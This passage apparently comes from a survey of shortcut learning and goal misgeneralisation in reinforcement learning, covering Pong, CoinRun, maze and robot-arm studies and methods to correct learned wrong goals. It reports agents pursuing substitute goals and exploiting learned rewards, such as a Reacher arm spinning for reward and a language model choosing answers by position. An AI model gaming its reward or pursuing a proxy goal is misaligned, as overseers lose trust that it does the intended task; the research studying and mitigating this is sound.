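The pruned agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In the ordinary game it won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the unpruned SCoBot and 16.4 for an agent that learned from pixels. Random play loses by 20.7.

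However, the agent can no longer react to the opponent, so it can't aim for the top of the court when the opponent is at the bottom. This didn't matter against the built-in opponent, which has trouble returning steep shots wherever it starts from. It could matter against a person, who might notice that the agent never takes advantage of a gap, but nobody tested this.

A more selective correction would remove only the vertical distance between the two paddles and keep the opponent's position for aiming. The design allows this, but it might not work because the neural network could recalculate the distance from the two paddles' positions. The tree would then have to imitate a network with the old fault.

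Changing the reward is another way to stop an agent from relying on the opponent without hiding the opponent from it. Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for staying level with the ball, mainly because points are rare early in training. With this reward, an untrained agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. They also report that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent, but they give no scores for this comparison.

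The researchers simulated the expert guidance in all these experiments by deciding for themselves what to prune and what to reward. For Pong, they pruned colours and several relations along with the opponent. The results show that the correction works once someone knows what to remove, but the experiments didn't measure how often a person who hadn't built the agent would find the fault in its tree, or how long it would take.

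### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for similar faults in other games in a follow-up study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They introduced HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games. They can't edit the games' code, so they overwrite values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Pong, while the ball is moving towards the agent, they keep resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous vertical position, so it stays still until the agent has returned the ball.

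The paper says in one place that the collection has more than 224 variations and in another that it has over 200. It gives the number tested as both 30 and 32, but the full list has 32 variations of 17 games.

Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stop. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts disappear. Blüml and colleagues chose easier variations because a lower score in a harder one could just mean that the agent can't cope with the extra difficulty.

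For comparison, people recruited online each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis includes the 128 who kept playing and had no technical problems.

To compare players with very different scores, Blüml and colleagues subtract what random play would achieve:

change = [(new score − random score in new game) − (old score − random score in old game)] ÷ |old score − random score in old game|

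In Pong, one agent's score fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent stood still. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, so the agent's advantage over random play fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. The table gives the same calculation for several kinds of player. DQN, PPO and IMPALA are reinforcement learning methods, and the agent with object masks saw pictures showing only where the objects were.

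| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, from pixels | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| PPO, from pixels | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA, from pixels | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO, with object masks | 19 | 12 | −18% |
| people | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The type of agent makes a difference. The agent with masks lost much less of its advantage than the PPO agent that saw the ordinary screen, even though it could still see the opponent. It also trained on 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so the simpler picture may not be the only reason. IMPALA did well here, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

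Across all the games tested, every type of agent did worse on the variations. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, 20%, and IMPALA's average score stayed above the level of expert human players. Agents that received objects instead of pixels were hardly affected by new colours. For example, when the player's boxer turned red in Boxing, PPO fell from 99 to −1 with pixels but stayed at 96 with object masks. The agents that received objects still did much worse in most games whose rules or movements had changed.

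People did better on 13 of the 15 variations. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered game has more police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because everyone played the altered game last. The figures for Pong are also uncertain, because games had as few as eight players each and scores varied widely. People also scored poorly at Pong, so the study shows only that they adapt better than the agents, not that they play better.

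### Is the paddle a bad reason?

One could object that the agents did nothing wrong. In the original game, the opponent always follows the ball and its paddle doesn't flicker, so an agent rewarded only for winning has good reason to use the paddle as a cue. The cue fails only because researchers rewrote the console's memory.

Blüml and colleagues answer that the simplified games show what the agent has learned. An agent that had learned to return the ball would do at least as well against an opponent that stands still. They see the drop in scores as a sign that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons, and they argue that researchers should routinely test agents on altered games.

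This reply shows that the agents depend on the opponent's paddle, but whether that is a fault depends on what the designers want. The dependence is fine if they only want high scores in the original game, but not if they want an agent that can return a ball, because the right place for the agent's paddle doesn't change when the opponent stops moving. Most people who train agents on Atari games care about the games only as a test of general ability, so the second standard seems more appropriate.

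The argument from easier games is weaker outside Pong, because a game that is easier for a person can still be very different from anything the network was trained on. When all the cars in Freeway stopped, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0, but no one knows whether it had relied on some irrelevant feature of the traffic or failed only because a screen where nothing moved was unfamiliar. The emptied streets in the driving study raised the same doubt. In Pong, the decision tree helps settle the question because it explicitly shows the comparison between the paddles.

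Other drops in score come from the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the monkeys and coconuts disappeared. An agent that has learned to earn points by punching has no targets without them. The monkeys were highly relevant to the score it was maximising, so the mistake is in what the game rewards, and pruning the monkeys from the agent's inputs wouldn't teach it to climb.

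### Penalising the wrong reasons

A network that takes pixels as input has no named "opponent" feature that people can remove, but they can still mark the irrelevant part of each image and train the network not to depend on it.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, developed a widely used way to do this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. They measure dependence by the input gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes when one input changes slightly. If a pixel's gradient is zero, a tiny change in that pixel has no effect. During training, the model tries to make the following total as small as possible:

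loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first sum penalises wrong answers. In it, yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to category k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that category. The second sum penalises wrong reasons. Aₙ_d is 1 if a person marked input d of example n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only the gradients of marked inputs add to this sum. The last sum keeps the model's parameters θ small. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the second and last sums.

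The delivery robot provides a simple illustration. In its score for returning to the charger, the gradient for the van is just the van's weight, w_v, which was 0.5. If a person marks the van as irrelevant, training minimises w_b² + w_v² + λ × w_v², with the two weights still adding up to 1, which gives

w_v = 1 ÷ (2 + λ)

With λ = 8, the van's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and with λ = 98 it drops to 0.01, but it never reaches zero. Ross and colleagues prefer a soft penalty to outright removal because people's marks may be imprecise.

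They tested the method on handwritten digits, adding a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade depended on the digit, so a 7 always had a darker square than a 3. In the test images, the shade was random. Without the squares, the network got 96% of test images right. With them, it got 99.6% right in training but only 55% in the test, and in one case it read a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level without the squares.

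Held-out images are a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be, because they contain the same squares and the network scores best on them when the penalty lets it use those squares. Ross and colleagues recommend raising the penalty's strength, λ₁, until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about the same size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in their tests.

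The method may not need many marks. In another experiment, a network could classify tiny images either by their corners or by three pixels in the top row, and it always learned to use the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 5% of the images made it use the three pixels instead. Marking 50 images, or about 0.2%, was enough if every training step included some of them. But a computer placed these marks exactly, and a person marking photographs would be slower and less precise.

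In explanatory interactive learning, the model presents its answer with an explanation, such as an attribution map, and the user corrects either of them before training continues. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) includes the penalty of Ross and colleagues among these methods, with the user's correction supplying the marks. A person could respond to an explanation of a learned reward in much the same way.

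### Marking regions while an agent learns

Using marks in reinforcement learning is harder because the agent's behaviour and the images it sees keep changing during training. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) let a trainer watch recordings of an agent, judge its actions as good or bad, and draw boxes around whatever matters for the decision. Their method, EXPAND, makes several copies of each image, blurring everything outside the boxes to different degrees, and trains the agent to value every action the same in the copies as in the original. This uses the counterfactual test for training, much like deleting irrelevant road users from driving data.

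Guan and colleagues tested their method on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, with a program in place of the human trainer. In the taxi game and Pong, the agent learned to play almost perfectly with 35% less experience than agents that received only good-or-bad judgements. Another method, closer to the right-reasons penalty, trained the agent's attention map to match the boxes, and the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games. They suggest that matching the boxes conflicted with the search for reward. Gaze training also compares two maps, but it worked for imitation, where the right action for each frame is fixed in advance.

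In Pong, the program that stood in for the trainer put boxes around the ball and both paddles, the same three objects that the attribution maps would later highlight. An agent trained with these boxes learns to ignore the background but can still follow the opponent's paddle. The study measured how fast agents learned and didn't test them with the opponent hidden, so it couldn't have detected this fault. A human trainer might well have drawn the same boxes, since the opponent does matter for aiming and a box marks an object as relevant without specifying what it is relevant to.

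Guan and colleagues also ran a small trial with human trainers on the driving game Enduro. An object detector drew the boxes, and the trainers only had to remove irrelevant ones or add any that were missing. In at most 30 minutes, the trainers gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes, compared with 2,405 without. The agent learned better with the boxes, so the extra effort seems worthwhile, although the researchers ran each method only three times.

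A person can also mark a few images and leave the rest to a model. In *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024), people clicked on the parts of an image that mattered for a robot's task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper. A separate network learned from these clicks to mark new images. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, has a similar option that starts from boxes instead of clicks.

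Liang and colleagues compared several ways of using the marks in four simulated tasks, including opening a door. The table gives average success rates for one type of network.

| What the robot's network received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| image only | 46% |
| marks only | 5% |
| image with unmarked parts darkened | 36% |
| image and marks as separate inputs | 58% |

Darkening everything outside the marks made the robot perform worse than it did with no marks. The marks helped only when the robot could still see the whole image. This supports using a soft penalty rather than removal, at least when a person or a network has placed the marks imperfectly.

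They also trained agents on other simulated tasks and then changed the background. Their agents scored 19% higher on average than the best alternative with random colours, and 35% higher with videos playing in the background. This suggests that the marks help an agent ignore irrelevant scenery. But the alternatives also processed images differently, and the test didn't include the same system without marks, so the marks may account for only part of the gain.

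### Features nobody suspects

All these methods depend on a person who knows which features are irrelevant. Attribution maps are supposed to help by showing the person what the model uses. Ross and colleagues found that maps of their digit network revealed the grey squares, but they had added the squares themselves, so they already knew about them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help users find misleading signals they don't already know about. They added such signals to image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then tried three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, scores for how much a chosen concept affects the output, and lists of the training images that most influenced an answer. None was effective when the user didn't already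 know about the signal, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also pointed to misleading signals in models that didn't use them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task and concludes, more mildly, that some may be effective. The two positions are compatible because how well an explanation works depends on the fault. On a map, a grey square in the corner of a digit looks suspicious to almost anyone, but an opponent's paddle looks like something a good player would watch, and a blur has no location for a map to highlight. A developer who doesn't suspect a fault can't know which kind it is.

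Ross and colleagues also offer a method that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to rely on different inputs. After several rounds, an expert compares the models and picks the one that uses the most sensible inputs. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy for ordinary digits. But by the last round, the models had started to use the squares again in some cases, so the expert's choice still matters.

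This method would be difficult to apply to Pong because the maps highlighted the ball along with both paddles. Marking the most important pixels could therefore penalise the next agent for watching the ball as well as for following the opponent.

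## The coin at the end of the level

The Pong agents relied on the wrong paddle but still played to win. In the video game CoinRun, the incidental feature becomes the agent's goal. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. The layouts varied so much that the agents had to learn general skills instead of memorising a route. The reward was correct in every level, but running to the end earned as much as going for the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before.

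### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is 2,000 levels in which running past the coin earns nothing.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. How often this happens was estimated by measuring how many coins an agent would collect if they were invisible. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level collected it a little more often than that, so they may still have been slightly attracted to it.

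In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. A little variety in training helped less here than in the first game. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

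In another version of the maze, where position didn't matter, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers meant it to pursue the colour or the shape, which nothing in training had indicated.

The last game has keys and chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show the keys it had already collected.

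The researchers built these coincidences into the games on purpose, but Shah and colleagues describe one that nobody planned. An agent had to visit coloured locations in a particular order, and sometimes had a partner that knew the order. Its reward depended only on its own visits, but it learned to follow the partner. A partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order could then lead the agent to do the same. Language models can make a similar mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose the position where the right answer appeared.

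### Lost skill or changed goal

An agent that scores badly in a new level may have lost its skill, or it may be skilfully pursuing something else. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path it takes. In one, the path comes from an agent heading for some goal *R*. In the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule *d* that reacts to what is in front of it without aiming at anything. Each explanation gets a probability that averages over all the possible goals or rules:

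p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) × prior(d)

They count a case as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. They tried this on four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
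|---|---|---|---|
| reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old place is about eight million times as likely under the agent explanation, so the test classifies it as purposeful. But a program had generated these paths to be clear examples of each kind. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on watching what the agents did. The definition also doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

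A loss of skill is easy to confuse with the competent pursuit of another goal. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. It trained in a small grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Even before anything was moved, people could see from the tree that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, which is an advantage over waiting for a failure. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, which looks more like a loss of skill.

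### Going right or going to the wall

"Go to the end" is still ambiguous, because the CoinRun agent might have learned either to move right or to reach the tall wall where the coin always was. Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by letting the agent pass through the wall. An agent that had learned to reach the wall should stop there or come back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right.

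The same network also includes a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and so guides the training of the actor, the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the estimate.

A developer who looked for the agent's goal in the critic would therefore have found the wrong one. The intervention on the wall is better evidence of the goal because it shows what the agent does when its situation changes, although the space beyond the wall was also new to the agent.

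### When a stray weight becomes a goal

T-ARTUE's weight on the helicopter's position could make the ship carry cargo when it should have taken shelter, but it couldn't make the ship chase the helicopter. The agent chose from types of goal that people had defined, and it used the position only as evidence for which type to choose. The CoinRun agent has no predefined list of goals. If it heads for whatever place it values most, a weight on a feature also draws it toward that feature.

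Suppose the agent gives each place in a level the score

score = w_c × coin + w_e × end

where *coin* is 1 if the coin is there and *end* is 1 at the end of the level. With the coin at the end, training requires only that w_c + w_e = 1. When the coin moves to the middle, its place scores w_c and the end scores w_e.

The agent goes to the coin if its weights are 0.7 for the coin and 0.3 for the end of the level. It has the right goal, and nobody would notice the stray weight on the end because collecting the coin ends the level. With the weights reversed, the agent passes the coin and runs to the end, so the irrelevant feature has become the goal. If both places are equally easy to reach, the agent's choice changes where the weights are equal.

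If reaching the coin takes a dangerous jump that lowers the coin's score by 0.5, even the agent with the better weights values the coin at only 0.2 and goes to the end of the level instead. The same agent can pursue the right goal in one level and the wrong one in the next. In Brown and Young's model, this switch is gradual because the difference between two options' scores sets the probability of choosing each. Options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time.

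Moving the irrelevant feature shows which of the two faults an agent has. If the agent follows the feature, the feature is its goal. If the agent instead switches between goals that people gave it, the feature is affecting its reasons for choosing between them.

### Which goal an agent acquires

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to adopt a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one or when they achieve it more often, as with keys and chests. Brown and Young went further and predicted an agent's preferences from its training history. They trained agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others had a second goal in a later stage. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

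The choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the clear-cut pairs in the remaining quarter. Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour did. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least effect.

This result can be reconciled with the maze in which the agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, if preferences depend on how noticeable each feature is to a particular network. Brown and Young's agents also favoured colour when the shape was less noticeable. After training on a red cross, an agent preferred crosses to red objects, but after training on a red diamond, it preferred red objects to diamonds. Their fitted strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

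Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened that feature and left the new one weak. For example, if an agent had already trained on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly reinforced red. Similarly, the delivery robot that started with a weight of 0.8 on its battery gave little weight to the van.

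The model used 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents and predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right in 77%. When Brown and Young excluded episodes where the agent reached neither object, these figures fell to 79% and 72%. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than the set of goals an agent has trained on.

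The model is the best available guide to which goal an agent will acquire, but it comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. It also needs a list of features, so it could compare the coin with the end of the level only after someone had thought of both.

### One bit from a person

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, let the agent produce the alternatives itself. They call this concept extrapolation, which means extending what an agent learned in training to new situations. Their method has four steps:

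1. Train on levels with the coin at the end, recording which situations earned a reward.
2. Explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, mainly by moving right, and save the images from the first 50 steps. The agent receives no reward in these levels.
3. Compare the new images with the old ones and produce two reward functions that both fit the training data. In CoinRun, one rewarded going right and the other rewarded getting the coin.
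4. Show a person an image that scores highly under each function. The person picks the one that shows success, and the agent trains on the new levels with the chosen function.

The choice between two images is one bit of information. Without it, the agent can be "prudent" and maximise the average of the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
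|---|---|
| random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| ordinary training | 59.13% |
| prudent, without the person's choice | 65.42% |
| with the person's choice | 71.70% |

Random moves do well because the coin often lies on the way. The ordinary agent did only 3.6 percentage points better than random moves, while the agent with the person's choice did 16.2 points better. The agent with the person's choice also turned back for a coin it had jumped over, whereas the ordinary agent kept jumping against the end wall. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so "solving" in the paper's subtitle is too strong.

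The person's task is very easy. If the method produced eight candidate goals, three yes-or-no answers could in principle identify the right one. But no number of answers would help if the intended goal weren't among the candidates, so the hard part is producing the right ones. Outsiders can't examine how the method does this because the algorithm is proprietary. The agent also had to see levels where the coin wasn't at the end before anyone could ask the question.

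### Asking a mentor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) left the faulty CoinRun agent unchanged and let it ask for help while playing. The mentor was another agent, trained with the coin in random places, which chose the first agent's next action whenever asked. The first agent did not learn from the mentor's choices, so the help could improve its behaviour but not correct its goal.

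They first had the agent ask when it was unsure what to do, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds from its behaviour in training. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the probabilities recorded in training, the agent asks about 20% of the time.

Help improved the agent's results, even when it rarely asked. But it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, which was the only difference from training.

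Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual observations. It worked better with the agent's internal summary of the screen than with the raw image, in which the coin takes up few pixels. Yet an agent that asked questions at random moments did about as well as this method, and clearly better than one that asked when unsure. The random questions probably helped because many came before the agent had passed the coin.

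To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. The one given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The one given only the agent's internal summary asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, and seemed to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Both did far better than asking at random.

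Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because the summary came from the network's second-to-last layer, and earlier layers might still represent the coin. But a method that relies on the agent's later layers or its choice of action is unlikely to detect that the coin has moved.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency was again hard to beat. Among programs trained with access to the test conditions, those that saw the raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. The test conditions differed from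 training in many ways, so this is evidence about asking for help in general, not only about mistaken goals.

Theoretical results are more encouraging. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor, even when some mistakes are permanent, while needing less and less help. This assumes that the agent can recognise situations unlike any it has met. CoinRun strains that assumption because a level with the coin in the middle looks almost the same as a training level, despite the important change in the coin's position.

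### A language model in the person's place

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the supervisor. They trained a maze agent with the cheese in or near the top right corner, and paused training two thirds of the way through to show GPT-4 a sample of the agent's paths and ask how the agent's goal might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 responded that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

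It also listed other possible problems, such as larger mazes and moving walls. The researchers had built the fault, so they knew to pick out the suggestion about location. Someone who didn't know the fault would have had to investigate the whole list.

They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of paths. They showed it each pair in both orders, because it tended to favour the second path. They trained a reward function on these preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training. They used the original mazes for this last stage, assuming that developers might not be able to change them.

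They tried different sizes for the region in which the cheese appeared. The feedback improved performance in new mazes for seven sizes, most for size 4. With the largest regions, the ordinary agent already learned a fairly general goal, so there was less to correct. For size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, the feedback didn't help.

The agent failed because it trained only in the original mazes, where the cheese is always in the corner. The new reward function was learned from GPT-4's judgements, which covered cases where the cheese was elsewhere, so it can penalise going to the corner in those cases. The agent never received that penalty in training.

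A more capable language model would probably judge the paths better, but it wouldn't remove this limit. GPT-4 could tell whether a path reached the cheese in only 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Nait El Barj and Sautory stress that GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, so a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the task.

### Searching for levels that separate the goals

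Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, change which levels the agent trains on. Their method depends on regret, which is the gap between what an agent scores and what it could have scored:

regret = best possible score in the level − agent's score in the level

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, so it averages 0.99. Ordinary training optimises the average score, so it may produce this agent if it stops within 0.01 of the optimum. But the agent's regret in the levels where the cheese is away from the corner is 1, the highest possible.

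In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent is within ε of the optimum for this objective, its average score on any mix of the available levels is within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the adversary finds the highest-regret levels and that the agent can see the whole level, though slightly weaker versions hold without these assumptions.

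They tested the idea in three games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. For ordinary training on random levels to work, the two goals had to differ in about 10% of levels in the first and third games and about 1% in the second, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

One adversary stores levels with high regret and replays them. In the game with the cheese in the corner, this worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. A second adversary also makes small edits to the stored levels. Given the exact regret, it prevented the fault in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

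The exact regret came from a program that solved each level, and such a program is rarely available for real tasks. A more practical method estimates regret by treating the agent's highest score so far in a level as the best possible. In keys and chests, the agent seldom got a high score by luck when chests were scarce, so the estimate missed much of the regret. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary random levels.

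If no training level separates the intended goal from the substitute, replaying old levels can't help. Editing levels can help, but only if the edits can move the cheese out of the corner. The designers don't have to know which substitute goal the agent has learned, but the range of possible levels has to include some that reveal it.

The method also needs a reliable reward in those levels, which is easy to provide for the cheese and the coin. But no reward function specified whether the yellow gem or the red line was right, so an adversary would have no regret to measure until somebody decided.

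### When asking can work

A person can make that decision in seconds if asked. Trinh and colleagues' agent asked at the wrong time because it was measuring uncertainty about its next action. An agent that has learned only to go right is certain what to do when it sees a coin in the middle of a level. It has only one goal, so its confidence doesn't show whether that goal is correct.

Concept extrapolation works better because the system keeps two explanations of the reward and asks about situations where they disagree, much as de Haan and colleagues used masks to represent different explanations of a driver's actions. The system can ask before it makes a mistake, but only if its network represents the features behind both explanations and it has a real or simulated situation in which those features don't occur together.

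A language model or a developer can also notice the second possible goal for the agent. The adversary in minimax regret training could be adapted to search for levels in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, and a person could then say which action is right. This would replace the reliable reward with a few human answers, but none of these studies tried it.

Even correct answers can leave a new ambiguity about what an agent has learned. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct, using a human engineer's labels that are always right. The agent might learn to recognise correct code, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both rules fit every label, but they give different answers on code that the engineer would misjudge.

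## Incidental features in rewards learned from people

The CoinRun agents received a correct reward and still learned the wrong goal. For many tasks, nobody can write down a correct reward. A passenger can tell a comfortable drive from an unpleasant one, but would struggle to put numbers on speed, lane position and distance to other cars. Developers can instead have a program infer the reward function from people's judgements, then train an agent to maximise it. The inferred reward can itself include an irrelevant feature, which an agent that learns well will then pursue.

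### From comparisons to a reward

In preference-based reward learning, a person looks at two trajectories, which are records of an agent's states and actions over a period of time, and says which is better. The usual model assumes that each trajectory has a total reward *r*, and that the person prefers B to A with probability

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If B's total is 4 higher, the probability of choosing B is 98%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. Brown and Young's model of how agents choose between objects uses the same probability rule.

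Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) note in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that people may find it hard to demonstrate a movement that involves every joint of a robot arm. They may also want something other than what they demonstrate. In an earlier study, Basu and others found that people expected to like an automated car that drove as they did, but preferred a more defensive one.

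Many rewards can fit the same comparisons because the probability depends only on the difference between two totals. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that must pick up a box big enough to hold toys. In every comparison, it picks up a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue box in the other, and the person always prefers the large one. As with the delivery robot's battery and van, the comparisons constrain only the sum of the weights on "large" and "red". The table shows three rewards in which these weights sum to 4.

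| Weight on "large" | Weight on "red" | Probability of preferring large red to small blue | Probability of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how often this goes wrong in simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

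Tien and colleagues used each task's true reward function in place of human judges. They trained an expert on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, so that the trajectories ranged from good to useless. Comparing every pair among 324 trajectories gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a neural network to predict these preferences, then trained an agent to maximise the reward the network had learned.

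| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agents had learned to maximise a reward, but it was the wrong one. In Reacher, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward, while the agent trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 on it.

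The Reacher agent got a high learned reward by folding its arm and spinning. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward network also received the arm's angles and speeds. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose reaching the target is worth 5 and each unit of speed is worth 0.1. At ordinary speeds of up to 10, speed adds at most 1 and rarely changes which trajectory scores higher. At a speed of 100, it adds 10, so spinning scores higher than reaching the target. Optimizing the learned reward therefore leads the agent to states where a minor error adds the most reward, and the held-out comparisons don't contain those states.

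The irrelevant features, which Tien and colleagues call distractors, were already in the robot's observations. Removing them greatly improved performance in Reacher, and the arm did worse the more of them remained.

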